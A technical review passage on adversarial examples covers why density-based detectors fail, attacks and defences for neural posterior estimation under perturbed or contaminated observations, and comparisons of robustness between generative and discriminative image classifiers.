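Estimating the density of a classifier's features instead of pixels had already failed to expose adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that fits a density to the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. An attack that makes the classifier confident in the wrong class probably moves the features towards the middle of that class, where density is high.

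### A nearly perfect model that can't see the attack

Detection can fail even when the density estimator is accurate. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, constructed an example in which a generative classifier is very close to the true distribution but an attacker can still fool it undetected.

The data have d dimensions and two equally common classes. With d = 100, one version of the example is:

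- Class 0 has 5% of its probability spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, and 95% over a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and radius 1.1.
- Class 1 has 0.5% of its probability in the same ball, and 99.5% in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3.

The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1, inner ball and shell alike.

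In 100 dimensions, the larger ball has 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times the volume of the inner one, so the model puts only 0.00007 of class 0 in the inner ball, where the true share is 0.05. The share of class 1 there is 0.005. The model's odds in the inner ball are therefore about 69 to 1 for class 1, when the correct odds are 10 to 1 for class 0.

The attacker takes an input from the thin shell, which the model correctly assigns to class 0, and moves it inwards by at most 0.1. The true label is still almost certainly 0, but the model now confidently predicts 1. The model's density at the input has also risen about 70-fold, so a low-density threshold won't flag it. This works for every input in the thin shell, which contains 47.5% of the data.

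The model looks excellent by ordinary measures. It classifies 97.5% of clean inputs correctly, when the best possible classifier gets 99.75%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model is

½ · [0.05 · log(0.05 · 13,781) + 0.95 · log 0.95] ≈ 0.14 nats

where the ½ appears because only class 0 contributes. The divergence in the other direction is even smaller, at about 0.03 nats.

The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. With d = 200, and shares of 0.001 and 0.0001 for the two classes in the inner ball, the divergence from the data to the model falls to 0.006 nats, while the model's odds for the wrong class rise to about 19,000 to 1. Fetaya and colleagues prove that such an example exists however small the required divergence and the perturbation are.

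Even the exact density of the data would not expose this attack, because the density rises about 800-fold when the input moves inwards. The attack stays within the data distribution, so the first premise, that adversarial examples have low density, is false here, and the quality of the density estimator hardly matters.

The example refutes any general guarantee, but it doesn't show that photographs are arranged this way. There is some evidence of on-distribution attacks for real images, at least simple ones. Athalye and colleagues found MNIST images that a generative adversarial network could produce and that looked almost the same as a real digit, but that the classifier labelled differently. Attackers have since used generative models to make perturbations look more natural, and *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that these are harder for existing detectors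 to catch.

### How little the label changes the likelihood

For photographs, a generative classifier's density for dogs differs far too little between images of cats and images of dogs to expose an adversarial example. The classifier therefore lacks the advantage it seems to have over a separate density estimator, which is that an image of a cat ought to be an outlier under its density for dogs.

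Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99999. It is enough for the log-likelihood under the correct class to exceed the others by

log 10 + log(0.99999 / 0.00001) ≈ 13.8 nats

Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as about 6, which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms. A CIFAR-10 image has a negative log-likelihood of about 7,500 nats under their model. The wrong label therefore changes the total by about 0.2%, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension.

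Turning a confident correct decision into an equally confident wrong one takes a shift of only about 28 nats between two classes. Clean images differ from one another by much more. Under Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN, an average photograph is 1.66 bits per dimension, or about 3,500 nats, from the 1% threshold. An attack that changes the label would have to lower the photograph's log-likelihood by that much to make it look like an outlier.

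Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and under the most probable wrong class. The gap between the two was much smaller than the variation between images.

The label's small effect also explains why maximum likelihood alone produces poor classifiers, since a model that ignores the classes loses at most the 3.3 bits per image. Fetaya and colleagues trained a Glow this way, with one Gaussian per class in z, and it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They raised this to 83.2% by adding a separate loss for the label and dividing the image's negative log-likelihood by its 3,072 dimensions, which gives the label far more weight. The likelihood worsened from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension. A PixelCNN++'s accuracy similarly rose from 25% to 86%, while its likelihood worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

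### Two attacks on a flow that classifies

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked two of these Glow classifiers, the one with the reweighted loss and another that reserves part of z for the class. Each classifier rejected any image that scored worse than a threshold of 1.4 bits per dimension for MNIST or 4 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST threshold accepted every clean test image, but the CIFAR-10 threshold rejected 21% of clean test images, far too many for most uses.

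The experiments used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients, and its detector-aware version adds a penalty whenever the image crosses the detector's threshold. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class and moves it towards the victim image while keeping the wrong label. Its detector-aware version treats rejected images as an eleventh class, "non-image", and starts from a real image of the target class.

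The table gives the percentage of attacks that both fooled the classifier and passed the threshold. Ranges cover the two models.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, unaware of the detector | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aware | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, unaware | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary, aware | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the allowed perturbation had an L2 length of 33 brightness levels, an average change of about 0.6 levels per value. Within this small budget, the detector-aware boundary attack succeeded every time. The Carlini–Wagner attack's 3–6% success rate is therefore due more to the limits of that gradient attack than to the detector, and testing with it alone would have made the density threshold appear to work.

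The 0% on MNIST is misleading for a similar reason. The boundary attack that ignored the detector got past it on up to 43% of images, so undetected adversarial examples exist. The detector-aware version does worse because it can't pass through images that the detector rejects, which blocks its route to the victim. A better search would presumably find at least the examples that the first attack found. The MNIST model seems harder to attack, since its allowed perturbation was much larger, but the experiment doesn't show that it is robust.

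### Blending two images

To see why the route is open on CIFAR-10 and mostly closed on MNIST, Fetaya and colleagues looked at the images along it. They took pairs of real images x₀ and x₁ from different classes, both correctly classified and accepted by the detector, and blended them:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

With α near one half, the result looks like a double exposure, which a good detector should reject.

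For MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, as one would hope. Every blend along the line passed the threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs. The blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one class to the other.

A simple Gaussian would also give a higher density to a blend of two samples. The average of two independent samples has half the variance of either one, so its expected log-density is higher by D/4 nats. For 3,072 dimensions this is 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension. Blending also lowers the contrast of photographs, and flows tend to give low-contrast images a higher density. The measured rise was small, perhaps because a blended image contains the edges of both originals, which offsets part of the gain.

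A detector that fails this test accepts images that belong to no class. A later classifier built from score-based models passes the test but still fails under attack, so passing doesn't make a classifier safe.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

To isolate one of the many differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. This makes the pixels hard to predict, while the digits remain easy to tell apart. The team also made versions with blurred backgrounds.

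| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly when they had sharp backgrounds, but blends of two images behaved as they had for CIFAR-10. Poor classification therefore can't fully explain the failure on photographs.

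Fetaya and colleagues blame variation unrelated to the class. You can predict most of an MNIST image's pixels once you know it shows a 7, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat gives you little information about the cat's position or what is behind it, and the likelihood depends mainly on such details. This is consistent with the label's small effect on the likelihood. However, they report only the blending test for these images, so they haven't shown directly that the backgrounds make attacks easier.

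### Why a reliable detector would be surprising

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

If an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result, the constructed classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the perturbed image for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε from x, and a robust detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance.

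This gives a test of whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. The PixelCNN threshold missed 0.3% of attacks and rejected 1% of clean images. At those rates, combining it with a classifier that is wrong on 8% of clean images would give a detector that is robust on at least 90.7% of images at a budget of 8 levels. That would imply a classifier with the same robustness at 4 levels, when the best known at the time of Tramèr's paper reached about 79%. Such an improvement would have been a breakthrough, but the detector turned out not to have been tested against the right attack.

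Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. The search would take an impractical amount of computing, so the result doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. But nobody knows how to use extra computing at test time to make a classifier that much more robust with the same training data, so large claims for detectors deserve the same suspicion as large claims for classifiers.

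### From densities to their gradients

Later detectors often use the gradient of the log-density, which a diffusion model estimates directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that adversarial images usually have larger gradients than natural ones, as one might expect if natural images sit near local peaks of the density and adversarial images sit on slopes. But the two groups overlap heavily at every noise level, so they average the gradient over many noise levels and compare the result with that of natural images. This method beat existing detectors on 12 attacks. However, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe it as vulnerable to adaptive attacks designed for diffusion models.

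Like PixelDefend, defences that repair images with diffusion models have proved less robust under better attacks. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, had 70.64% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that later evaluations with better attacks gave 46.84% and 45.83%, and one that also controlled the randomness gave 16.8%. The last figure may understate accuracy when the defender can keep the random numbers secret.

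Yuezhang and Wei also tested whether these repairs work by bringing the image back to the original, and found that they move it further away. With standard sampling, the average L2 distance to the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64. The repaired images as a group did become more like natural images, but methods that produced more natural images weren't reliably more robust, so an image can return to the data distribution and still be misclassified.

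Zhou and colleagues assume that attacks push inputs off the natural distribution, but instead of judging each image by its density, they compare a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The comparison uses the spread of the classifier's features and how those features respond to added noise. With a perturbation budget of 4 levels, the test detected attacks almost every time from batches of ten images, and it also withstood an adaptive attack that they designed. However, it responds to any difference in these statistics, so a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it.

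## Conditional flows in scientific inference when the observation is perturbed

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters θ, such as the infection rate of a disease, into data x, and want to infer the parameters from an observation. By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(θ | x) is proportional to the likelihood p(x | θ) times the prior p(θ), which describes what they believed before seeing the data. But most simulators can only produce data and can't compute the likelihood, which is how probable a given data set is for given parameters.

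Neural posterior estimation (NPE) gets around this with a flow:

1. Draw many parameters from the prior and run the simulator on each, which gives pairs (θ, x).
2. Train a flow on these pairs to minimise the average of −log q(θ | x), where q is the flow's density.
3. For a new observation x, draw z from a Gaussian and run the flow backwards to get samples of θ.

The density q comes from applying the usual change-of-variables formula to θ. The observation x is only an extra input to the flow's networks, as Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) describe in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*. The flow doesn't compute a density for x, so a strange observation gives an ordinary-looking posterior and no low density that might alert the user.

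The last step takes seconds. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard alternative, explores the parameter space again for each observation and can take hours. NPE is "amortised", meaning that one training run covers every later observation.

Minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to q, averaged over the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data sets that the simulator produces when its parameters are drawn from the prior. Training doesn't constrain q on data outside this distribution.

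### Three causes of a wrong posterior

- **An adversarial perturbation**, here of the observation x, usually changes many values slightly.
- **Contamination** replaces a few data points with values from another process, such as accidental key presses in a reaction-time experiment. These values can be arbitrarily extreme.
- **Simulator mismatch** means that no parameter value makes the simulator reproduce the distribution of the real data, the definition used in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025).

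Contaminated data and data from a mismatched process are OOD inputs because the network was trained only on the prior predictive distribution. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* that the posterior may be biased when the observation falls outside the typical set of the simulated data.

A wrong simulator also harms MCMC, but more predictably. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, MCMC converges to the parameters that bring the simulator closest to the true process in KL divergence. An amortised network, by contrast, can drift from the posterior that the simulator implies, and its output may then reflect its training data and architecture, as *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains.

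### How far a correct posterior should move

Suppose an unknown mean μ has the prior N(0, 1), and each of n measurements follows N(μ, 1). The exact posterior mean is the sum of the measurements divided by n + 1. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) shows that adding one outlier c shifts the posterior mean by c/(n + 2) on average. With ten measurements and an outlier of 100, the average shift is 8.3, or 29 posterior standard deviations.

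The posterior from their trained network moved by almost exactly this amount for outliers from −100 to 100. The network therefore computed the right posterior even for data far outside its training distribution. That posterior was useless because the statistical model makes no allowance for outliers, and MCMC would have given the same answer.

For small perturbations, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, derive the exact shift when the simulator is linear, with x = Aθ + b plus Gaussian noise. Adding δ to the observation moves the posterior by

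KL = ½ δᵀ I δ, with I = Λ⁻¹ A Σ Aᵀ Λ⁻¹

where Λ is the covariance of the noise and Σ that of the posterior. The worst δ lies along the eigenvector of I with the largest eigenvalue. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, no eigenvalue exceeds 1/σ², so a perturbation of length ε moves the exact posterior by at most ½(ε/σ)² nats. Precise measurements thus make a posterior legitimately sensitive. Only movement beyond that of the exact posterior is the network's error.

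### Attacks on six simulators

Gloeckler and colleagues attacked NPE by searching for the δ, within a length limit, that maximises KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ). They trained masked autoregressive flows on 100,000 simulations and searched for δ with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. At a tolerance of 1, the L2 length of δ can be at most the average standard deviation of the simulated data. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the noise's standard deviation times the square root of the number of values.

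| Simulator | Parameters | Data values | Attack length at tolerance 1 | Typical noise length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 10 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Predators and prey | 4 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 784 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Spiking neuron | 7 | 200 | 18.3 | 1.4 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 50 | 0.30 | varies |
| Epidemic on a grid | 2 | 900 | 0.22 | varies |

At tolerances from 0.1 to 2, the attacks always moved the posterior further than random perturbations of the same length did. On every simulator except the linear one, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

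The linear exception makes sense because the exact posterior is about equally sensitive in most directions. With σ = 0.1 and the entries of A drawn from a standard Gaussian, a random perturbation produces, on average, nearly 90% of the largest possible KL divergence. When attacked, most networks trained on 100,000 simulations came close to the exact posterior's maximum, while those trained on 1,000 could far exceed it.

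For three of the other simulators, comparisons with MCMC show how much of the change in the network's posterior was error. For the digits, the exact posterior hardly changed under attack while the network's changed drastically, and the predator–prey model behaved similarly. For the epidemic, the exact posterior also moved substantially, but the network's posteriors still looked arbitrary and were far from the exact ones. In one example, the attack created a simulator mismatch by making infections rise again at the end of an outbreak, which the simulator can't produce.

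The neuron experiment has no MCMC comparison, and its perturbation is 13 times as large as typical noise, so the exact posterior may also have moved far. But simulations with parameters from one attacked posterior estimate produced two voltage spikes where the recording had one, so that estimate was clearly wrong.

Gloeckler and colleagues also measured coverage, which is how often the true parameters fall inside a region that should contain them with a stated probability. Stronger attacks concentrated the posteriors on the wrong parameters, and coverage fell much more than under random perturbations.

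Low coverage on perturbed observations doesn't by itself prove that the network is wrong, because the exact posterior loses coverage too. For example, if θ has the prior N(0, 1) and is measured once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, shifting the measurement by 0.1 lowers the coverage of the exact 90% interval to 74%, and shifting it by 0.3 lowers the coverage to 9%.

### Penalising sensitivity

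For any smooth q, a small perturbation changes the posterior by about ½ δᵀ I δ, where I is now the Fisher information matrix:

I = E[ ∇ₓ log q(θ | x) (∇ₓ log q(θ | x))ᵀ ]

The average is over θ drawn from q. Gloeckler and colleagues add β times the trace of this matrix to the training loss. The trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue and takes much less computation. The method also doesn't require generating attacks during training.

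With 100,000 simulations, training took 60 seconds without a defence and 250 with the penalty. Adversarial training took 770 seconds, and TRADES, which penalises the KL divergence between the posteriors for clean and attacked observations, took 2,790. All three defences greatly reduced the effect of attacks. An ensemble of ten flows and training with random noise barely helped.

The penalty also worked on a 31-parameter simulator of three neurons in a crab's stomach. Without it, simulations from the attacked posterior no longer matched the recordings, but adding it made them match both the clean and the attacked recordings.

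The penalty also makes the posteriors too wide. For the single measurement with noise of 0.1, the exact I is 99. If q is a Gaussian with a mean linear in x, a penalty with β = 0.01 lowers I to 32 but makes the posterior variance 2.9 times the exact one. The exact posterior had no error to correct, so the extra width is entirely lost information. A very large β would make the network return the prior whatever the data.

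Gloeckler and colleagues say that this bias remains even with unlimited training data. In an appendix, they find instead that the excess variance vanishes, but only because they sum the training loss over all simulations while averaging the penalty.

On the six simulators, intermediate values of β made the posteriors much more stable while reducing the log-likelihood on clean data only slightly. The tests used only gradient-based attacks, so a gradient-free attack on the penalised networks would be a useful check.

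### Contaminated reaction times

Wu and colleagues' main experiment used the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain fast two-way choices. In the model, evidence accumulates at some average rate until it reaches one of two boundaries. Another parameter, the non-decision time, is the time taken to perceive the stimulus and move the hand. It must be shorter than the shortest reaction time, so a single fast, accidental key press can distort its estimate.

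They measured influence by adding one contaminant to 200 representative trials and recording how far each posterior mean moved. Contaminants with reaction times under a second lowered the estimated non-decision time and raised the estimated distance between the boundaries. They then replaced a growing share of the trials in one condition and found that replacing one in 100 was enough to reach the breakdown point, where estimates become unacceptable.

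When the data included several reaction times of 0.01 seconds, some posterior means for the non-decision time were negative. The prior allows only positive values, so the exact posterior mean can't be negative. These results therefore reflect errors in the network's approximation as well as the sensitivity that the model implies.

Their remedy is to contaminate the training data. Each simulated trial has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random choice with a reaction time from a folded Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values. This changes the model, so the network learns the posterior for data that may contain outliers. The breakdown point rose to about 25% for contaminants of both 0.01 and 20 seconds. Contaminants spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds protected better against long outliers but worse against short ones, so choosing the contaminant distribution requires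 some idea of which outliers to expect.

On clean data, the robust network's errors were roughly 14% to 32% larger than the standard network's, depending on the parameter, and its posterior variances were 37% to 75% larger. For the mean of a Gaussian, the same method increased the variance by only about 10%.

Wu and colleagues also used real data from three people who judged the brightness of images. People told to respond quickly should need less evidence and so have closer boundaries. On the raw data, the robust network found this pattern but the standard one didn't. The true parameters are unknown. The simulated tests used contaminants fixed at one value, not values chosen by an attacker.

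### Detecting a mismatch

Most NPE networks first compress the data into a few summary statistics, and a common test checks whether these summaries are unusual. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) describes a version in which training pushes the summaries towards a Gaussian distribution. The test then uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between samples of real and simulated data, and compares it with the values that simulated data alone produce.

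Whether this works can depend entirely on the summary, as *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) points out. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose nine of ten measurements are ordinary values around 0 and one is 12. Their average is about 1.2, which is unremarkable because the averages of simulated data sets have a standard deviation of 1.05. Their variance, however, is about 14, while the simulator's is 1. Because the average is enough to infer μ, a network may discard the variance, which contains the evidence of contamination.

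Some errors cannot be detected by any test on the data. If an instrument adds 0.5 to every reading, the data look exactly like data from a larger μ. With 100 readings, the posterior mean is then about five posterior standard deviations from the true value.

### Correcting the posterior

Elsemüller and colleagues tested methods that train the network to produce similar summaries for real and simulated data. This helped with noise and other effects missing from the simulator, but it could fail when the prior was wrong. If ten measurements average 5 under the prior N(0, 1), the exact posterior mean is 4.5, because the data largely outweigh the prior. A method that treats the unusual average as an error would pull the estimate back towards 0.

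Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, keep the trained network unchanged and correct its input. They search for the summary whose predicted data are closest to the observed data in MMD, and give it to the network. They avoid the log-likelihood as a measure of fit because it has no lower limit, so a few outliers could dominate it. The MMD limits their influence. With a Gaussian kernel of height 1, contaminating 5% of a distribution moves it by at most 0.07 in MMD, however extreme the outliers are. They make the correction only when the MMD indicates a mismatch.

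*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) instead gives more weight in training to simulations that resemble the observation. This reduces extrapolation but makes the training specific to one data set.

Adding noise to the training data works well when the noise resembles the actual mismatch. *MA-SBI* (2026) reports how much of the gap to an ideal reference this method closed on four benchmarks:

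| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Drift diffusion | 99% |
| Epidemic | 97% |
| SLCP (five parameters) | 20% |
| Two Moons (two separate peaks) | −21% |

The negative figure means the noise made the result worse. The mismatch was small in the first two benchmarks, and larger or of a different kind in the others.

Self-consistency training aims to reduce the network's own errors. By Bayes' rule, p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x) equals p(x), which is the same for every θ. Schmitt and colleagues replace the true posterior with the network's estimate q and penalise the variance of the ratio's logarithm across values of θ. If q is a Gaussian of the right width but its mean is two standard deviations off, the variance is 4, while a perfect q gives zero. The calculation requires a likelihood, or a second network that approximates one, but not the true parameters.

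The self-consistency loss can therefore use real observations. Mishra et al. (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, found that inference stayed accurate even on data far outside both the simulated and the real training data. "Accurate" means close to the posterior that the assumed model implies. In the example with ten measurements and an outlier of 100, a perfectly self-consistent network's estimate would still move by 8.3.

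## Generative and discriminative classifiers compared

A generative classifier can be robust even if its density estimates are fragile, because its decision depends only on how the class densities differ. There is also an old argument that generative classifiers should be more robust than discriminative ones. A discriminative classifier can rely on any feature that separates the classes in its training data, and its class probabilities add up to 1 even if the image shows nothing recognisable. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so an image should need most of the features of a lorry to get a high density under the "lorry" class.

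The usual measure is robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because nobody can check every perturbation, researchers report the accuracy under particular attacks, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. If one model in a comparison faces weaker attacks than the other, it looks more robust than it is.

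Testing a generative and a discriminative classifier on the same perturbed images doesn't make the comparison fair. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) found that perturbations transferred fairly well between generative classifiers, but not between generative and discriminative classifiers in either direction.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a widely used, fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one needs no gradients. A sound evaluation also needs attacks adapted to the defence, which a fixed set can't provide.

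### Handwritten digits

The best results for generative classifiers come from MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one variational autoencoder per digit. Each has a decoder G that turns a short code z into an image, and the classifier scores an image x under class y by

max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

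The penalty is larger for unusual codes. A variational autoencoder normally has a second network that estimates the code z from the image. Schott and colleagues dropped this network after training because an attacker could fool it. For each class, they instead tried 8,000 random codes and improved the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This score comes with a guarantee. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the nearest one that the correct class's decoder can produce, and d_c the same distance for another class. A perturbation of length ε can increase d_y by at most ε and reduce d_c by at most ε. If we ignore the penalty, the label can't change as long as

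ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

With the penalty included, the guaranteed L2 distance averaged 0.69 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code, and Schott and colleagues think it nearly does.

The table gives the percentage of digits that each model still classified correctly after the best of many attacks. An attack could make an L2 change of up to 1.5, an L-infinity change of up to 0.3, or a change to any 12 pixels. "Binarised" means the model first turns every pixel black or white.

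| Model | L2 | L-infinity | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Generative classifier | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Generative classifier, binarised | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It does best under the L-infinity budget, for which it was optimised, and badly under the others. The generative classifier shows nearly the opposite pattern because its score depends on Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget in the table.

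Binarisation explains much of the 77%, since it raises even an ordinary network from 0% to 64%. A slightly larger L-infinity budget would also have reversed the ranking, because the median change needed to fool the binarised generative classifier was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the adversarially trained network.

The choice of attacks mattered as much as the budget. Every gradient-based attack with an L2 budget left the adversarially trained network with at least 88% accuracy, but the gradient-free boundary attack reduced it to 37%. The generative classifier searches over codes, which makes ordinary gradients unavailable, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this could give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that moves the image towards the nearest image that the wrong class's decoder can produce. No single L2 attack reduced the generative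 classifier's accuracy below 83%, and all of them together reduced it to 80%.

They also started from random noise and searched for images that a model would label with at least 90% confidence. The search produced unrecognisable images that met this threshold for the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks, but it failed on the generative classifier.

None of this carried over easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the generative classifier got only 54% of unperturbed images right.

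### The same parts in a different order

Schott and colleagues compared very different architectures, so their models differed in more than whether they were generative. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma came closer to a controlled comparison. They built seven classifiers from the same kind of components, each relating an image, a label and a latent code, and changed only which of these variables predicts which. In one generative version, the code predicts both the label and the image, so the image's density affects the decision. In one discriminative version, the image predicts the code and the code predicts the label, so the image's density cancels out of the decision.

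Two of the generative classifiers classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the researchers used MNIST and a two-class problem, distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs. The generative classifiers were generally more robust than the discriminative ones on both, but they were still vulnerable. On MNIST, projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 reduced the accuracy of the four generative classifiers to between 6% and 31%. Adding momentum to the attack reduced it to between 2% and 9%, and the classifier that had scored 31% fell to 5%.

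When the classifiers had to tell aeroplanes from frogs, the same momentum attack with a budget of 0.1 (about 26 brightness levels) reduced accuracy to 14% to 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a large perturbation, however. With half the budget, projected gradient descent left accuracy at 67% to 84%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the robustness came from gradients that were useless to an attacker. A gradient-free attack was much weaker than the gradient attack, leaving accuracy on MNIST at 56% to 79% rather than 2% to 30%, so the gradients were informative. But adding momentum strengthened the gradient attack, which shows that the basic version wasn't making full use of them.

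Some of the robustness of generative classifiers may come from the bottleneck created by the latent code z rather than from modelling the image. A discriminative classifier that had to pass all its information through z was relatively robust to single-step attacks, and shorter codes improved robustness to L-infinity attacks.

To get a usable classifier for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers fitted the generative models to features from a discriminative network instead of to pixels. The resulting classifier was about 90% accurate on clean images and clearly more robust than the original network. This is encouraging, but the classifier is only partly generative.

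### A flow that classifies ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built a flow that could compete with an ordinary classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It has affine coupling layers and one Gaussian per class in z. The training loss is

L_X + β · L_Y

where L_X rewards a high density for the image, whatever its class, and L_Y rewards the correct label. They trained versions with different values of β and compared them with a ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network.

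They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 images to make each model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The last column of the table gives the average change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Bits per dimension | Clean accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 0.016 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 6.1 | 71.7% | 0.014 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 8.7 | 73.7% | 0.012 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 12.4 | 74.6% | 0.009 |
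| Flow, β = 32 | 22.7 | 76.2% | 0.008 |
| Flow, label loss only | 47.0 | 76.3% | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 77.4% | 0.008 |

The attack succeeded on every image for all of these models. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that fooling the generative classifier takes roughly twice the perturbation, but this is true only at the top of the table. At β = 1, the attack needs a change of about four brightness levels instead of two, but accuracy is ten percentage points lower. The flows nearly as accurate as the ResNet are no harder to fool than it is.

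The factor of two is also rough. The attack uses a weight to balance the size of the perturbation against the attack's success, and the researchers used the same weight for every model. Tuning the weight for each model might have produced smaller perturbations.

The flows with the lowest β were also wrong with more confidence. Under the basic attack, those with β = 1 and 2 gave the wrong class a probability of almost 100%, compared with 67% for the ResNet.

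One advantage of a flow is that its density can be used to detect the attack. Mackowiak and colleagues used a typicality test, which at β = 1 detected the basic attack with an AUROC of 92%. When they modified the attack to also push the image's log-density towards the training median, the AUROC fell to 75% and the change needed rose to 0.031. At β = 2, the same modification reduced the AUROC from 77% to 37%, with a change of only 0.019.

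The attack evaded the test by lowering the contrast throughout the perturbed images, which raises the density and offsets the drop that the adversarial noise causes.

### A score-based classifier with no robustness

The classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) had neither the mediocre accuracy nor the poor densities that might explain the flow's weak results. It used a score-based diffusion model with the class label as an extra input, and computed log p(x | y) for each class with the probability flow equation. On CIFAR-10 it classified 95.04% of clean test images correctly, almost the same as a comparable discriminative network (95.42%), and scored 3.11 bits per dimension. In earlier generative classifiers, getting either high accuracy or good densities had meant giving up a good deal of the other.

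Projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, both with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels and with an L2 budget of 0.5, an average change of about 2.3 levels per value. The test used only 216 images because one pass to compute the gradients took about 90 minutes. That sample is large enough for this conclusion, because if the true robust accuracy were above 1.4%, the chance of seeing no correct answers in 216 independent tries would be below 5%.

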